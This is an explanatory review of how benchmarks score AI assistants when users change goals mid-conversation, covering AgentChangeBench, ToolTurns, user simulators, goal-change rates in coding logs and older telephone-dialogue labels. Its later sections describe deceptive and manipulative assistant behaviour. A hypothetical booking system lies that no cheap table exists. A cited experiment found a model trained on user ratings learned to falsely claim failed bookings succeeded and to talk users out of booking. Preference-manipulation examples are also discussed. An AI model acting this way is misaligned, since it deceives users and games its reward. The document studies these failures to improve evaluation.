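Two assistants can end the restaurant conversation with the same correct booking, even if one changes the party size as soon as the user mentions a fifth guest and the other keeps offering tables for four until the user has repeated the request twice. They get the same score if only the final goal is checked. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) criticises tau-bench's final check for not measuring efficiency, intermediate progress or the quality of the conversation.

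The ranking of assistants can also depend on the turn at which they are scored. Among the four leading coding agents in *UserSWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ranked last through the third turn but had resolved the most tasks by the eighth.

An evaluator can partly score the sequence by scoring the assistant on each goal while the user holds it and measuring how quickly the assistant follows each change.

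### The goal lists in AgentChangeBench

In *AgentChangeBench*, Rana, Man and colleagues (2025) assembled 315 customer-service tasks (50 in banking, 100 for an airline and 165 in retail), each with an ordered list of goals. They adapted 164 of the airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to tau-bench, and created the rest. They report results separately for the adapted tasks ("old") and the ones they created ("new").

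A typical list of goals for a banking customer is authentication, transactions, and then a dispute. These three goals require two switches, which Rana and colleagues call shifts. The simulated customer moves to the next goal after four turns on the current one, after the agent has taken a helpful step, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else. The agent never sees the list, but the customer often announces the change.

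Each customer also follows one of five personas: polite and methodical, easily distracted, impatient, curious, or suspicious. The persona affects how the customer raises a change. For example, an impatient business traveller might add a request with "While we're at it", and a nervous one might suddenly remember a worry. It is hard to tell how much the personas matter, because the published figures conflict. For the curious customer, the recovery rate is 75.6% in a table and 92.2% in the text.

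### A success rate with partial credit

Rana and colleagues replace the usual pass or fail with a weighted average, the task success rate (TSR):

TSR = 0.25 × information + 0.45 × actions + 0.30 × assertions

The first component is the share of required facts that the agent told the customer. The second measures whether the agent used the right tools with the right details. The third is the share of written statements about the agent's behaviour that are true, such as "Agent verified customer identity before processing card unlock". The second component has the most weight because tool use changes the company's records. The first has the least, since a higher weight could encourage agents to recite facts without helping anyone.

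The three components cover the whole conversation, so the TSR doesn't show which goals the agent achieved. In one published banking task, the customer wants to unlock a card and then dispute a charge of $149.99. The scored actions include verifying the customer's identity and unlocking the card, but not filing the dispute.

Suppose an agent unlocks the card correctly and ignores the dispute. It gets full marks for actions. It probably meets three of the four assertions, missing only the one about guiding the customer through the dispute. Of the three required facts, it might mention the account number but not the disputed amount or the transaction number. If the items within each component count equally, its score is

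0.25 × 1/3 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.30 × 3/4 = 0.76

An agent can therefore miss the second of two goals entirely and still score 76%. Scoring each goal separately would give one success and one failure.

The weights can also decide which agent ranks first. On the old airline tasks, the published TSR is 64.84% for GPT-4o and 60.38% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Applying the stated weights to their published components reverses the order, giving 54.5% for GPT-4o and 55.5% for Claude. Perhaps some adapted tasks lack a component and the evaluation program redistributed its weight, but Rana and colleagues do not explain the difference.

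### Three recovery times

To measure how quickly an agent follows a change, Rana and colleagues count the turns from the customer's message introducing the new goal to each of three events:

- **Acknowledgment:** the agent explicitly acknowledges or addresses the new goal.
- **Tool use:** the agent makes its first relevant tool call.
- **Outcome:** the evaluator judges that the agent has achieved the goal.

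In their example, the customer changes goal at turn 10. The agent acknowledges the change at turn 12, calls a relevant tool at turn 13 and achieves the goal at turn 15. Subtracting 10 from each gives recovery times of (2, 3, 5). If an event never happens, its time is infinite, so an agent that acknowledged the new goal and called a relevant tool at the same turns but never achieved the goal would get (2, 3, ∞).

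These times show where an agent gets stuck. A long acknowledgment time suggests it didn't notice the change. A short one followed by a long wait for the first tool call means it noticed but was slow to act. Zou and colleagues' SR(k) curve can't separate these cases because it counts only the actions needed to reach the final goal.

An average recovery time has to leave out the infinite values, where the agent never recovers, so it should be reported with a recovery rate. *MM-tau-p²* (2026), which measures recovery from errors instead of goal changes, divides the total number of recovery turns by the number of errors the agent recovered from. By this measure, an agent that fixed only the easy errors could look faster than one that also fixed the difficult ones.

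After the conversation, a language model reads the transcript and the allowed list of goals and returns the turn numbers of the shifts and the three events. Any shift it misses is left out of the results. It found 90 shifts for GPT-4o and 101 for Claude on the same new airline tasks, so the two recovery rates don't cover the same set of shifts. Some of the difference in counts may be real, because an agent that ends a conversation early never faces the later shifts.

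### Why the agent that recovered more often succeeded less

On those tasks, GPT-4o recovered from more shifts than Claude but had a lower success rate. Newer models have replaced both, so their results are useful mainly as a test of the metrics.

| New airline tasks | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts found by the judge | 90 | 101 |
| Shifts recovered | 92.2% | 79.2% |
| Shifts with a transfer to a human | 7.8% | 19.8% |
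| Information | 41.78% | 61.56% |
| Actions | 58.08% | 66.92% |
| Assertions | 76.50% | 81.33% |
| Task success rate | 59.53% | 69.90% |

The reversal comes from the definition of recovery. Rana and colleagues count a shift as recovered if the agent acknowledged the new goal and did not transfer the customer to a human, even if the agent never called a tool or achieved the goal. Recovery times of (2, 3, 5) and (2, ∞, ∞) therefore both count as recovered.

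All seven of GPT-4o's unrecovered shifts were transfers, as were 20 of Claude's 21. The gap in recovery therefore reflects how often each agent transferred the customer, and is almost no evidence of whether it noticed the change. Claude did better on all three components of the success rate, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4o ahead on these tasks.

A transfer to a human can also be the right response. In a sample run of the card task, GPT-4o unlocked the card, but the dispute tool returned an error. The customer then asked about wire transfer limits, which weren't on the task's goal list. GPT-4o checked the account, found no limits there and transferred the customer to a human. None of the banking tools is designed to look up wire transfer limits, so probably only a human could answer. Under the recovery rule, the handoff makes this a failed shift. If GPT-4o had only said that it couldn't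 find the limits, the shift would have counted as recovered.

The recovery rate would be more informative if it counted a shift as recovered only when its outcome time was finite. Rana and colleagues define outcome time, but their tables do not report how many shifts ended with the new goal achieved.

Two of their other comparisons are less reliable. A summary table presents Claude's results on the old retail tasks as results on the new ones. The same table lists a 48.6% recovery rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the new airline tasks, but the detailed table has no such entry, and the researchers write that they lacked the credits to assess those runs.

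### How pass^k can be zero when the success rate is 50%

Rana and colleagues present the TSR as an alternative to pass^k, the reliability measure from tau-bench. Yao and colleagues define pass^k as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If the agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

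where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The more familiar pass@k requires only one success in k attempts.

Suppose an agent attempts each of three tasks three times. It succeeds every time on the first task, twice on the second and never on the third.

| | First task | Second task | Third task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass^1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 55.6% |
| pass^2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 44.4% |
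| pass^3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33.3% |

Rana and colleagues describe pass^k as "the fraction of k independent runs that succeed". For three runs, that gives 55.6%, which is the average success rate, or pass^1. This average doesn't fall as k rises, so it can't show whether an agent is consistent.

They report that pass^k often dropped to zero on the new tasks while the TSR stayed between 40% and 60%. This is possible under either definition because a run counts as a success only if it meets every requirement. If every run misses at least one, even pass^1 is zero. The agent that unlocked the card but ignored the dispute would score 0.76 on the weighted measure and zero on the strict one.

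Rana and colleagues interpret the gap as partial progress that pass^k hides, but a faulty checklist could produce the same pattern. On the information component, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude scored only 11.44%, 14.38% and 14.71% on the new retail tasks, compared with between 58% and 79% on the old ones. Rana and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's low score to excessive requests for confirmation. But since all three models did badly, it seems more likely that the new tasks require facts that a good agent has little reason to mention. The published banking example supports this explanation, since its required facts include the amount and the transaction number, which the customer already knows, even though the rules for writing tasks exclude such facts.

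If pass^k uses the same checklist, those facts alone would make almost every retail run fail. They can lower the weighted rate by at most 25 points, and that rate's separate components make the problem easy to spot.

### A separate verdict on each request

Newer benchmarks come closer to scoring goals individually. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) scores three requests in each of 2,620 conversations. The opening request leaves out details that the agent has to ask for. For example, one user asks when an upcoming big game is but doesn't say that it involves the Lakers, a basketball team. After the agent submits an answer, the simulated user asks a follow-up question that builds on the conversation, and later asks a second one.

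A language model judges each request from the part of the transcript that covers it, and a request passes only if the agent fully met the user's need. These are the results for six of the nine agents, in percent.

| Agent | First request | Second request | Third request | All requests pooled | Conversations with all three resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.6 | 39.8 |
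| GLM-5.2 | 74.1 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 67.9 | 37.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 73.5 | 65.5 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.7 | 63.9 | 62.0 | 64.5 | 33.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 26.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 65.2 | 51.5 | 49.0 | 55.2 | 24.9 |

An all-or-nothing score would give only the last column. Scoring each request separately shows that the best agent, Opus 4.8, resolved about seven requests in ten. If its successes were spread at random, it would have resolved all three requests in about 34% of conversations. It actually did so in 39.8%, so its failures tend to occur in the same conversations, perhaps because some problems are harder than others.

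All nine agents did worse on both follow-ups than on the first request. This suggests that they struggle as the user's goal changes, but the way Gholami and colleagues divide the transcript could also contribute to the decline. When the judge assesses a follow-up, it isn't given the tool results from earlier requests. Suppose an agent looks up a game and the record includes the venue. If the user then asks where the game is, the agent can answer correctly without another search, but the judge is given nothing that supports the answer. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge this problem but have not measured how much of the decline it explains.

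GPT-4o-mini wrote the opening requests in advance, while Qwen3-32B wrote the follow-ups during the conversation, so the follow-ups may be harder. Some of the decline for GPT-OSS is a formatting problem, because in 56.1% of its conversations it gave an answer without using the command that marks a request as finished.

Human annotators broadly agreed with the judge about success (kappa = 0.68). This supports comparing agents with clearly different scores, but gives weaker support for ranking Opus 4.8 above GLM-5.2, which scored only 1.7 points lower.

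*ToolTurns* also has a separate quality score that covers consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability. GPT-5.4-mini ranked first on quality and second to last on success. On one problem, it scored 0.925 out of 1 for quality but failed all three requests. Across the nine agents, the rank correlation between quality and success was only 0.23. Like the recovery rate in *AgentChangeBench*, the quality score measures how well an agent behaves and can't replace a check of whether it achieved the goal.

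An agent may also satisfy a later request before the user makes it. *CirrusBench* (2026), a benchmark of cloud-service support, divides each task into chronological subtasks and reports the share the agent resolves. It also counts the subtasks the agent skips and treats a higher number as better. If an agent processes four subtasks successfully and skips two, its efficiency index is 2/(4 − 1), or 0.67. This avoids penalising an assistant whose first answer makes the next question unnecessary.

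### Goals that change or leave the list

In *ToolTurns*, the user finishes with one request before making the next, so no goal is revised or withdrawn. Scoring is harder when a goal can end without being achieved. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) tracks the separate objectives in tau-bench tasks. A language model identifies them from the customer's instructions and gives each one a status as the conversation proceeds: not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or user error. A completed objective keeps its status unless the conversation shows that something undid it.

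This record would show when the agent met each objective, but it has no status for an objective the customer withdraws. In the tau-bench task about the water bottle and the desk lamp, the customer drops both exchanges and returns the bottle instead. The tracker would have to mark the exchanges as not attempted or failed, even though the agent was right not to make them. It also can't add an objective that the customer brings up later, such as the question about wire transfer limits.

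Even when the list of goals is complete, someone has to write a test for each one. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model judge only to extract evidence from the assistant's response, then applies fixed rules to that evidence to determine a pass or fail. Its simulated user works through a series of aims, but it scores only the final response. When people audited 100 of the scenarios, they accepted the scoring criteria in 89. If each goal in a sequence of three needed its own criteria, and the same error rate applied independently to each, only about 70% of sequences would have valid criteria for all three goals.

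In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) obtain the tests automatically. Their benchmark, Drift-Bench++, links related tasks from existing benchmarks, and its simulated users move between them. The researchers first run each task to confirm that it has a known correct outcome, so the evaluator has an answer for whichever goal is current. The benchmark measures reaction time from a change of goal to the first proposal the user accepts, so an agent can't improve its time merely by acknowledging the change, as it could in *AgentChangeBench*. The simulated users can also change their goal without stating the new one in full, so the agent often has no announcement to acknowledge.

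## Do scripted goal changes resemble those of real users?

An assistant can fail a test with a changing goal because the simulated user didn't follow the script, though evaluators usually assume it did. If the script adds a fifth guest but the simulated user never mentions one, an assistant that books a table for four has done nothing wrong. Even if the simulated user follows the script exactly, the score predicts little about real conversations unless real users change their goals in similar ways.

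### How often simulated users depart from their goals

Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, tested five language models as simulated users on tasks from tau-bench and MultiWOZ. Each simulated user had a goal and up to ten turns with an assistant built on GPT-4o mini. To check whether the simulated user kept to its goal, the researchers split the goal into parts and updated each part's status after every turn.

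| Part of the goal | Example | Status at the start | How the status changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| User profile | Lives in New York | Aligned | Misaligned permanently after any contradiction |
| User policy | Reveals little about themselves | Aligned | Misaligned permanently after any contradiction |
| Preference | Prefers an aisle seat | Misaligned | Aligned once the user expresses it |
| Task objective | Book a flight | Incomplete | Attempted, then complete |
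| Requirement | Add one checked bag | Incomplete | Attempted, then complete |

"Attempted" means the simulated user made a proper effort but something outside its control, such as an assistant error, blocked it. Mehri and colleagues count this as a success for the simulator. A language model assigns the statuses, which matched those from human annotators 85.7% of the time in 30 conversations.

With only a written prompt, the simulators failed on between 9% and 39% of the parts, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Many of these failures were in how the simulated users behaved. On the tau-bench retail tasks, the five models followed the user policies only 37% to 46% of the time, but they attempted or completed at least 96% of the task objectives. A customer who should be secretive but chats freely will usually still ask for the right thing, but may spoil a scripted reveal by giving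 away a detail before the assistant has to ask for it.

Mehri and colleagues also read about 50 conversations with two of the smaller models and sorted the failures by type. In 33% of the failures, the simulator forgot or confused part of the goal, for example by returning two items when it should have returned one and exchanged the other. In 23% it contradicted its instructions, as when a customer without credit card details invented some. In 21% it ended the conversation too early or never ended it. In the rest, it ran out of turns (12%) or concentrated on one part of the goal at the expense of the others (11%).

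The simplest remedy was to show the simulator the current statuses before each reply. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on the airline tasks from 81.8% to 87.2%, but lowered Gemma 3 27B's average on a harder set of MultiWOZ goals from 83.0% to 73.9%. Training worked better for small models. Mehri and colleagues first trained two of them on conversations produced by a larger model that was shown the statuses, then used reinforcement learning to reward replies that fitted the goal. Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 61.3% to 75.4% on the MultiWOZ goals but gained only about one point on the retail tasks.

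The goals in these tests never change, so the failure rates don't measure how often a simulator skips or mistimes a scripted goal change. To measure that, the tracker would have to record which version of the goal applied at each turn. Its current statuses don't cover goals that have been replaced or abandoned.

### How a simulator's mistake changes the assistant's score

Mehri and colleagues describe a conversation in which a simulated customer accepts a refund as store credit, contrary to its goal. An agent that issues the credit has done what the customer agreed to, but it fails if the benchmark compares the final records with the original goal.

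With a scripted goal change, the error can also work in the assistant's favour. Suppose the script tells the user to ask for a table for four, then change to five once the assistant has found a restaurant. The evaluator scores the booking against the scripted final goal, a table for five.

| What the simulated user does | What the assistant books | Result | Why the result misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
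| Never mentions the fifth guest | Table for four | Fail | The assistant booked what the user asked for |
| Says goodbye while announcing the fifth guest | Table for four | Fail | The assistant had no turn in which to react |
| Asks for five in the first message | Table for five | Pass | The assistant had no change to follow |
| Changes to five, then slips back to four | Table for five | Pass | The assistant ignored the user's last instruction |

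There is no reason to expect the false failures and false successes to cancel out. They may also affect some assistants more than others, since an assistant that asks many questions gives the simulator more turns in which to lose track.

An evaluator can prevent this kind of drift by having an ordinary program write the user's messages from a schedule, as Tack and colleagues mostly do. The program won't omit the fifth guest by mistake, but it also can't respond to what the assistant says, and people presumably change their minds partly because of what they hear.

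### What happens to scores when people replace simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 tau-bench tasks, and compared their conversations with those of 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, with a highest success rate of 77.8%.

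Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to simulators being too cooperative and giving too much information at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29% of people's. A customer who states everything at the start leaves the agent little to find out, so an evaluation may contain fewer reveals than its designer intended.

Simulators also seemed to change direction more often than people. A search found phrases such as "On second thought" in 19.1% of GPT-4o's turns and 8.4% of people's. These phrases don't necessarily signal a goal change. In the published example, the simulated customer offers an email address instead of some other detail while pursuing the same goal. Counting goal changes by searching for such phrases would therefore produce too high a count, especially in simulated conversations.

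A second comparison found that success rates with simulated customers were too low on some tasks and too high on others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 tau-bench retail tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. The levels were based on five runs of each task with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. On the tasks that GPT-4o never completed in those runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with human customers in the United States. On the tasks it had completed in three of the five runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

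Part of the first gap probably comes from how the researchers selected the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the hardest group were likely to look easier on any second attempt. Selection explains the fall from 60% to 39.0% less well, because chance should move tasks in the middle of the range up about as often as down. Averaged over the six levels, the success rate is 50% with simulated users, by construction, and was 45.2% with people, so comparing only the averages would hide most of the disagreement.

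An agent's measured success rate depends partly on which model simulates the user. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the losses that benchmarks attribute to changing goals are smaller than this nine-point difference. A fair comparison between fixed and changing goals therefore needs the same simulator in both conditions, and preferably a repeat with another one.

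Telling a simulator to act more like a person may not work. Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to reflect their findings and tested them on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

The human results aren't a perfect standard either, because the participants in both studies were acting out assigned tasks. When conversations failed tau-bench's automatic check, participants in Zhou and colleagues' study still considered 70.6% of them successful. The agent may have solved the problem in another valid way or correctly refused something the company's policy forbade. Some participants may also have forgotten part of the assignment, as the paid callers in the Cambridge telephone studies did. Participants in both studies had no plans of their own to revise, so neither study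 shows how often customers change their goals.

### How often goals change in real conversations

Benchmark designers often assume that changes of mind are common. For example, Chen and Huang (2025) motivate their test in *Exploring Conversational Adaptability* with train bookings, where travel plans often change. Measuring how often users change their minds requires records of people pursuing their own goals.

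Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected such records from programmers who had agreed to publish their conversations with coding agents. The collection holds almost 18,000 sessions. A language model, GPT-5.4, read a timeline of each session, listed the user's distinct goals, decided whether the goal had changed, and put the user into one of four groups:

- **Expert nitpickers** give precise corrections but keep the same goal.
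- **Vague requesters** leave most decisions to the agent.
- **Mind changers** alter the goal or requirements during the session.
- **Other** covers sessions that are too short or unclear to classify.

Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code and 8.0% of the rest, which works out to about 6.6% of all sessions. One mind changer first wanted to hide a command from a program's interface, then decided to remove the command entirely.

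This figure measures something narrower than the share of sessions with a goal change. The labelling instructions are to choose the dominant pattern and avoid relying on one isolated incident, so a programmer who revises one requirement in a long session may count as a nitpicker. But the label doesn't separate revisions from switches, and it could include people who finished one job and started another. Two human annotators agreed on 71 of 90 sessions (kappa = 0.662), and GPT-5.4 matched the agreed labels in 69% of 100 test sessions. With so many errors, the true share of such a small group could be much higher or lower. Baumann and colleagues warn against accepting the labels uncritically.

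Their labels for individual messages don't provide a count of goal changes either. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. Pushback includes corrections, rejections and reports that something doesn't work. Examples from the labelling instructions show how these categories cut across the kinds of goal change:

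| Example message | Label | Possible effect on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| "actually the API uses POST not GET" | Correction | None: a reveal, or a correction of the agent's mistake |
| "on second thought, skip the tests" | Correction | Retraction |
| "now add a login page" | No pushback | Addition or switch |
| "change the button color to blue" | No pushback | Addition or revision |

The pushback rate therefore includes many messages that leave the goal alone and leaves out some that change it.

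Abandonment is even harder to count in this collection. The logging tool saves a session with the code the programmer eventually commits, so it loses any session in which the programmer gives up on the agent's work entirely. Baumann and colleagues report an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. They estimate that it would fall to 58.6 if these missing sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each deserved a zero. The 20% is an assumption that can't be checked against the logs.

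There is stronger evidence that real users make incomplete requests. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, sampled 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A language model classified more than 23% as lacking something essential for a good answer. One person asked for places to park near 72nd Street with no other details. These users may supply the missing details later, or they may not have decided on them yet. The researchers tested their classifier on artificial queries, so its accuracy on real ones is less certain.

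### Timing, wording and frequency

Scripted goal changes often come on a schedule or with a clear announcement. *AgentChangeBench* can move its customer to the next goal after four turns, Tack and colleagues introduce changes with stock phrases, and the turnbacks added to MultiWOZ come after the conversation seems to be over. Tack and colleagues acknowledge that a real user might revise one request and start another in the same message.

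The coding logs suggest that some redirections depend on what the agent has just done. Users made 14.7% of their interruptions as the agent finished planning and was about to start work, although that step makes up only 0.1% of the agents' actions. Some of these users were probably rejecting a bad plan, while others may have realised from a reasonable plan that they wanted something else. A script that changes the goal after a fixed number of turns can't reproduce either reaction, but a simulator could wait until the agent presents a plan or a draft before changing it.

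Clear announcements probably make a test easier than real use, but the number of changes makes it harder. Every conversation in Tack and colleagues' main experiment can contain two revisions and two switches, whereas in the coding logs, only about one session in fifteen falls in the mind-changer group. Including so many changes helps find weaknesses, but the resulting score doesn't estimate everyday performance.

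GPT 5.5's success rate on programming tasks fell by six points in that experiment. If goal changes caused the same drop in 6.6% of real sessions and the others had no goal changes, the average success rate would fall by roughly 0.4 points. Even if the true share were 30%, the average would fall by less than two points, but the entire loss would occur in sessions where users changed their goals.

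## Should it matter who caused the change?

If programmers sometimes redirect an agent because of what it has just done, the agent can be a cause of the changed goal. The restaurant user gave up on a cheap table because the assistant reported that none was free. An evaluator who scores only the final goal accepts a moderately priced table without checking whether that report was true.

The same revision from cheap to moderate could have four different causes:

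- The user thought again and decided that the occasion deserved a better restaurant.
- The world refused, because every cheap restaurant was full.
- The system erred. It searched the wrong day and missed a cheap table that was free.
- The system steered the user, for example by denying that cheap tables existed because moderate ones were easier to book.

In all four cases, a moderate table satisfies the final goal but not the opening request, so each standard gives all four the same score. Most people would probably give the assistant credit in the first two cases but not in the other two.

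### Labels that record who gave way

Developers of telephone systems had labels for part of this problem. *Parameters for Quantifying the Interaction with Spoken Dialogue Telephone Services* (Möller, 2005) lists seven of these labels, which an expert assigns from the log of a call.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | Success on a task that has a solution |
| SCs | Success after the system relaxed a constraint |
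| SCu | Success after the user relaxed a constraint |
| SCsCu | Success after both relaxed a constraint |
| SN | Success in finding that no solution exists |
| Fs | Failure because of the system |
| Fu | Failure because the user did not cooperate |

Möller was proposing a set of standard measurements to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telephone standards. The ITU published *Parameters describing the interaction with spoken dialogue systems* (2005) that October, and ITU (2011) extended the set to systems that combine speech with other ways of communicating.

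SN gives a system credit for a call in which the user got nothing. In an earlier paper, *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*, Danieli and Gerbino (1995) tested an Italian train timetable service and defined success as giving callers the information they required when the database contained it. This definition doesn't specify how to count a caller who asks for a train that doesn't exist.

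Current agents could still earn or lose an SN. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) gives them impossible tasks, such as finding a product that doesn't exist, and lets them report the problem or message the user. They often ignore the signs that the task can't be done. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a phone. When a preferred option is unavailable, the agent should tell the user, then offer an acceptable substitute or stop. Some agents kept looking for other ways to get the same item. Others bought a substitute without asking, or skipped the item without telling the user.

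Applying Möller's labels to the restaurant example shows how much depends on whether a cheap table was free.

| Cheap table free? | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No | Assistant reports this and the user accepts a moderate price | SCu |
| No | Assistant widens the search itself and books a moderate table | SCs |
| No | Assistant reports this and the user gives up | SN |
| Yes | Assistant books it | S |
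| Yes | Assistant offers it, but the user now prefers a moderate restaurant | SCu is the closest |
| Yes | Assistant says there is none and the user accepts a moderate price | SCu from the transcript, arguably Fs after a check |

SCu can cover all four causes because it records who relaxed the constraint but not why. An annotator who reads "no cheap tables are free" can't tell from the transcript whether the statement is true. The labels also don't cover a change from four guests to five, which replaces a constraint without relaxing it.

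Möller calls the attribution of failure tentative because the system's behaviour influences the user's. For example, if a Communicator caller settled for a different trip after repeated recognition errors, it would be unfair to label the call Fu (failed because of the user).

Researchers can also lose these distinctions when they calculate a score. In a study of 24 people using a voice-controlled home, Möller gave each completed subtask a one and each failure a zero, so a success after the user gave something up counted the same as any other. A statistical model using these scores and four other measures explained about 9% of the variation in users' ratings of overall quality. Replacing the scores with users' own judgments of success raised that to 31%. This may be because users cared about what they had to give up, but people who are pleased with a system may also be quicker to report success.

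### Two invented booking systems

In a hypothetical test, 100 users each ask for a cheap table, and one is available for every user. System X books it for 70 of them. Its search crashes for the other 30, who leave without changing their request or getting a booking. System Y tells all 100 users that no cheap table exists and offers a moderately priced one. It books that table for the 95 users who accept, and the other five give up.

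| How the evaluator scores | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Against the opening request | 70 | 0 |
| Against the final goal | 70 | 95 |
| Möller's labels, using only the transcripts | 70 | 100 |
| Möller's labels, after checking which tables were free | 70 | 0 |

Scoring against the final goal puts Y ahead by 25 points, although Y gave no user the cheap table they asked for. The labels make this worse if the annotator believes the transcripts. That annotator would label the 95 bookings SCu and the five users who gave up SN, because Y appears to have correctly established that no solution existed. An annotator who checked the database would label all 100 conversations Fs.

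Now suppose no cheap tables were free. Y's conversations could be the same word for word, but its statements would be true and the 100 successes would be deserved. Scoring against the opening request would still give it zero. To tell the honest Y from the dishonest one, the evaluator needs to know which tables were free.

Training could produce something like Y, even though nobody is likely to build it on purpose. A developer who rewards a system for meeting the final goal rewards Y's behaviour more than X's. Simulated users that relax constraints create the same incentive.

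There is experimental evidence that language models can learn this sort of behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model negatively when it mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to continue as if it hadn't tried to book. It also learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they were sure they wanted to visit New York in this weather.

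That question can change the user's goal. If the user drops the trip, there is no longer a failed booking to rate. The experiment doesn't show how often a model would steer real people this way, because every simulated user in this setting gave feedback that the model could exploit. The reward came from ratings rather than a check against the user's final goal, but a check against only that goal would have the same weakness.

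### Which preferences should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that act for someone while also changing what that person wants. Standard models use one fixed reward function, which assigns a value to each thing the system does. The paper lets the reward function change over time and calls the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

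At step t, the world is in state sₜ, the system takes action aₜ, and the world moves to state sₜ₊₁. The person's state of mind is θₜ, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Write R(θ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) for the value that someone in state of mind θ would give to that step. A course of events with H steps can then have at least three different values, depending on whose judgment counts:

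- Initial preferences: U = Σₜ R(θ₀; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- Final preferences: U = Σₜ R(θ_H; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- Moment-by-moment preferences: U = Σₜ R(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Each sum runs from t = 0 to H − 1. The three formulas correspond roughly to scoring against the opening request, the final goal and the current goal at each turn. System Y's lie changes θ even if the user's taste in restaurants stays the same, because θ includes beliefs.

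Carroll and colleagues compare the formulas using an example about a man called Bob. At each step, a system can show him a conspiracy theory or do nothing. Bob initially values seeing one at −100, but seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at +100.

With moment-by-moment preferences, three steps of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert Bob. With final preferences, one step is enough, because the converted Bob values his own conversion at +100. With initial preferences, the system does not convert him.

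But following a user's initial preferences also protects bad starting points. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one and tries to bring him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Following initial preferences can even lead a system to change someone. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that follows his initial wish encourages him to become one, and he then values each step of that life at −10.

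| Preferences used | Unwanted influence | Legitimate change |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Less reward for steering, but it can still happen, as with Derek | Blocked, because later preferences don't count |
| Final | Rewarded most strongly, because earlier objections don't count | Allowed |
| Moment by moment | Rewarded if later gains outweigh earlier objections | Allowed |

For a restaurant booking, scoring each turn by the user's preferences at that moment would often make little difference, because almost all the value comes from the final booking, and by then the user has accepted the moderate price. The evaluator could deduct points at the turn where Y fails to offer a cheap table, but Y would still gain points overall if the booking earned more than the deduction, as happened with Bob.

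*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, an earlier paper by Carroll and others (2022), found a similar reversal when it simulated users of a recommender system. In one comparison, an ordinary recommender outscored one trained with a penalty for shifting preferences, 7.49 to 5.28, when each was scored by the preferences users had after it influenced them. Scored by users' initial preferences, the ordinary recommender got −0.08 and the penalized one got 6.21.

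### Comparing the system with no system at all

Carroll and colleagues also consider five other standards. One uses the preferences people would have developed without the system, and another forbids the system from changing how preferences develop. Others have the system plan only one step ahead or treat one set of preferences as correct. The researchers find that each of the eight standards either can produce unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

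Their most cautious proposal, ParetoUD, starts by comparing the system with doing nothing. If π is the system's way of behaving, π₀ is doing nothing, and EU is the expected total value, then the system must satisfy

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(π₀; θ) for every state of mind θ that the person could reach.

Under ParetoUD, the person must not be worse off by any of their possible preferences. It also rules out a system if another acceptable system would do at least as well by every set of preferences and better by at least one.

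This rule would treat the two booking systems sensibly. Y might pass the first test, since even someone who wants a cheap table may prefer a moderately priced one to nothing. It would fail the second if users who accepted a moderate price would have been at least as happy with a cheap table, because a system could have booked the cheap one.

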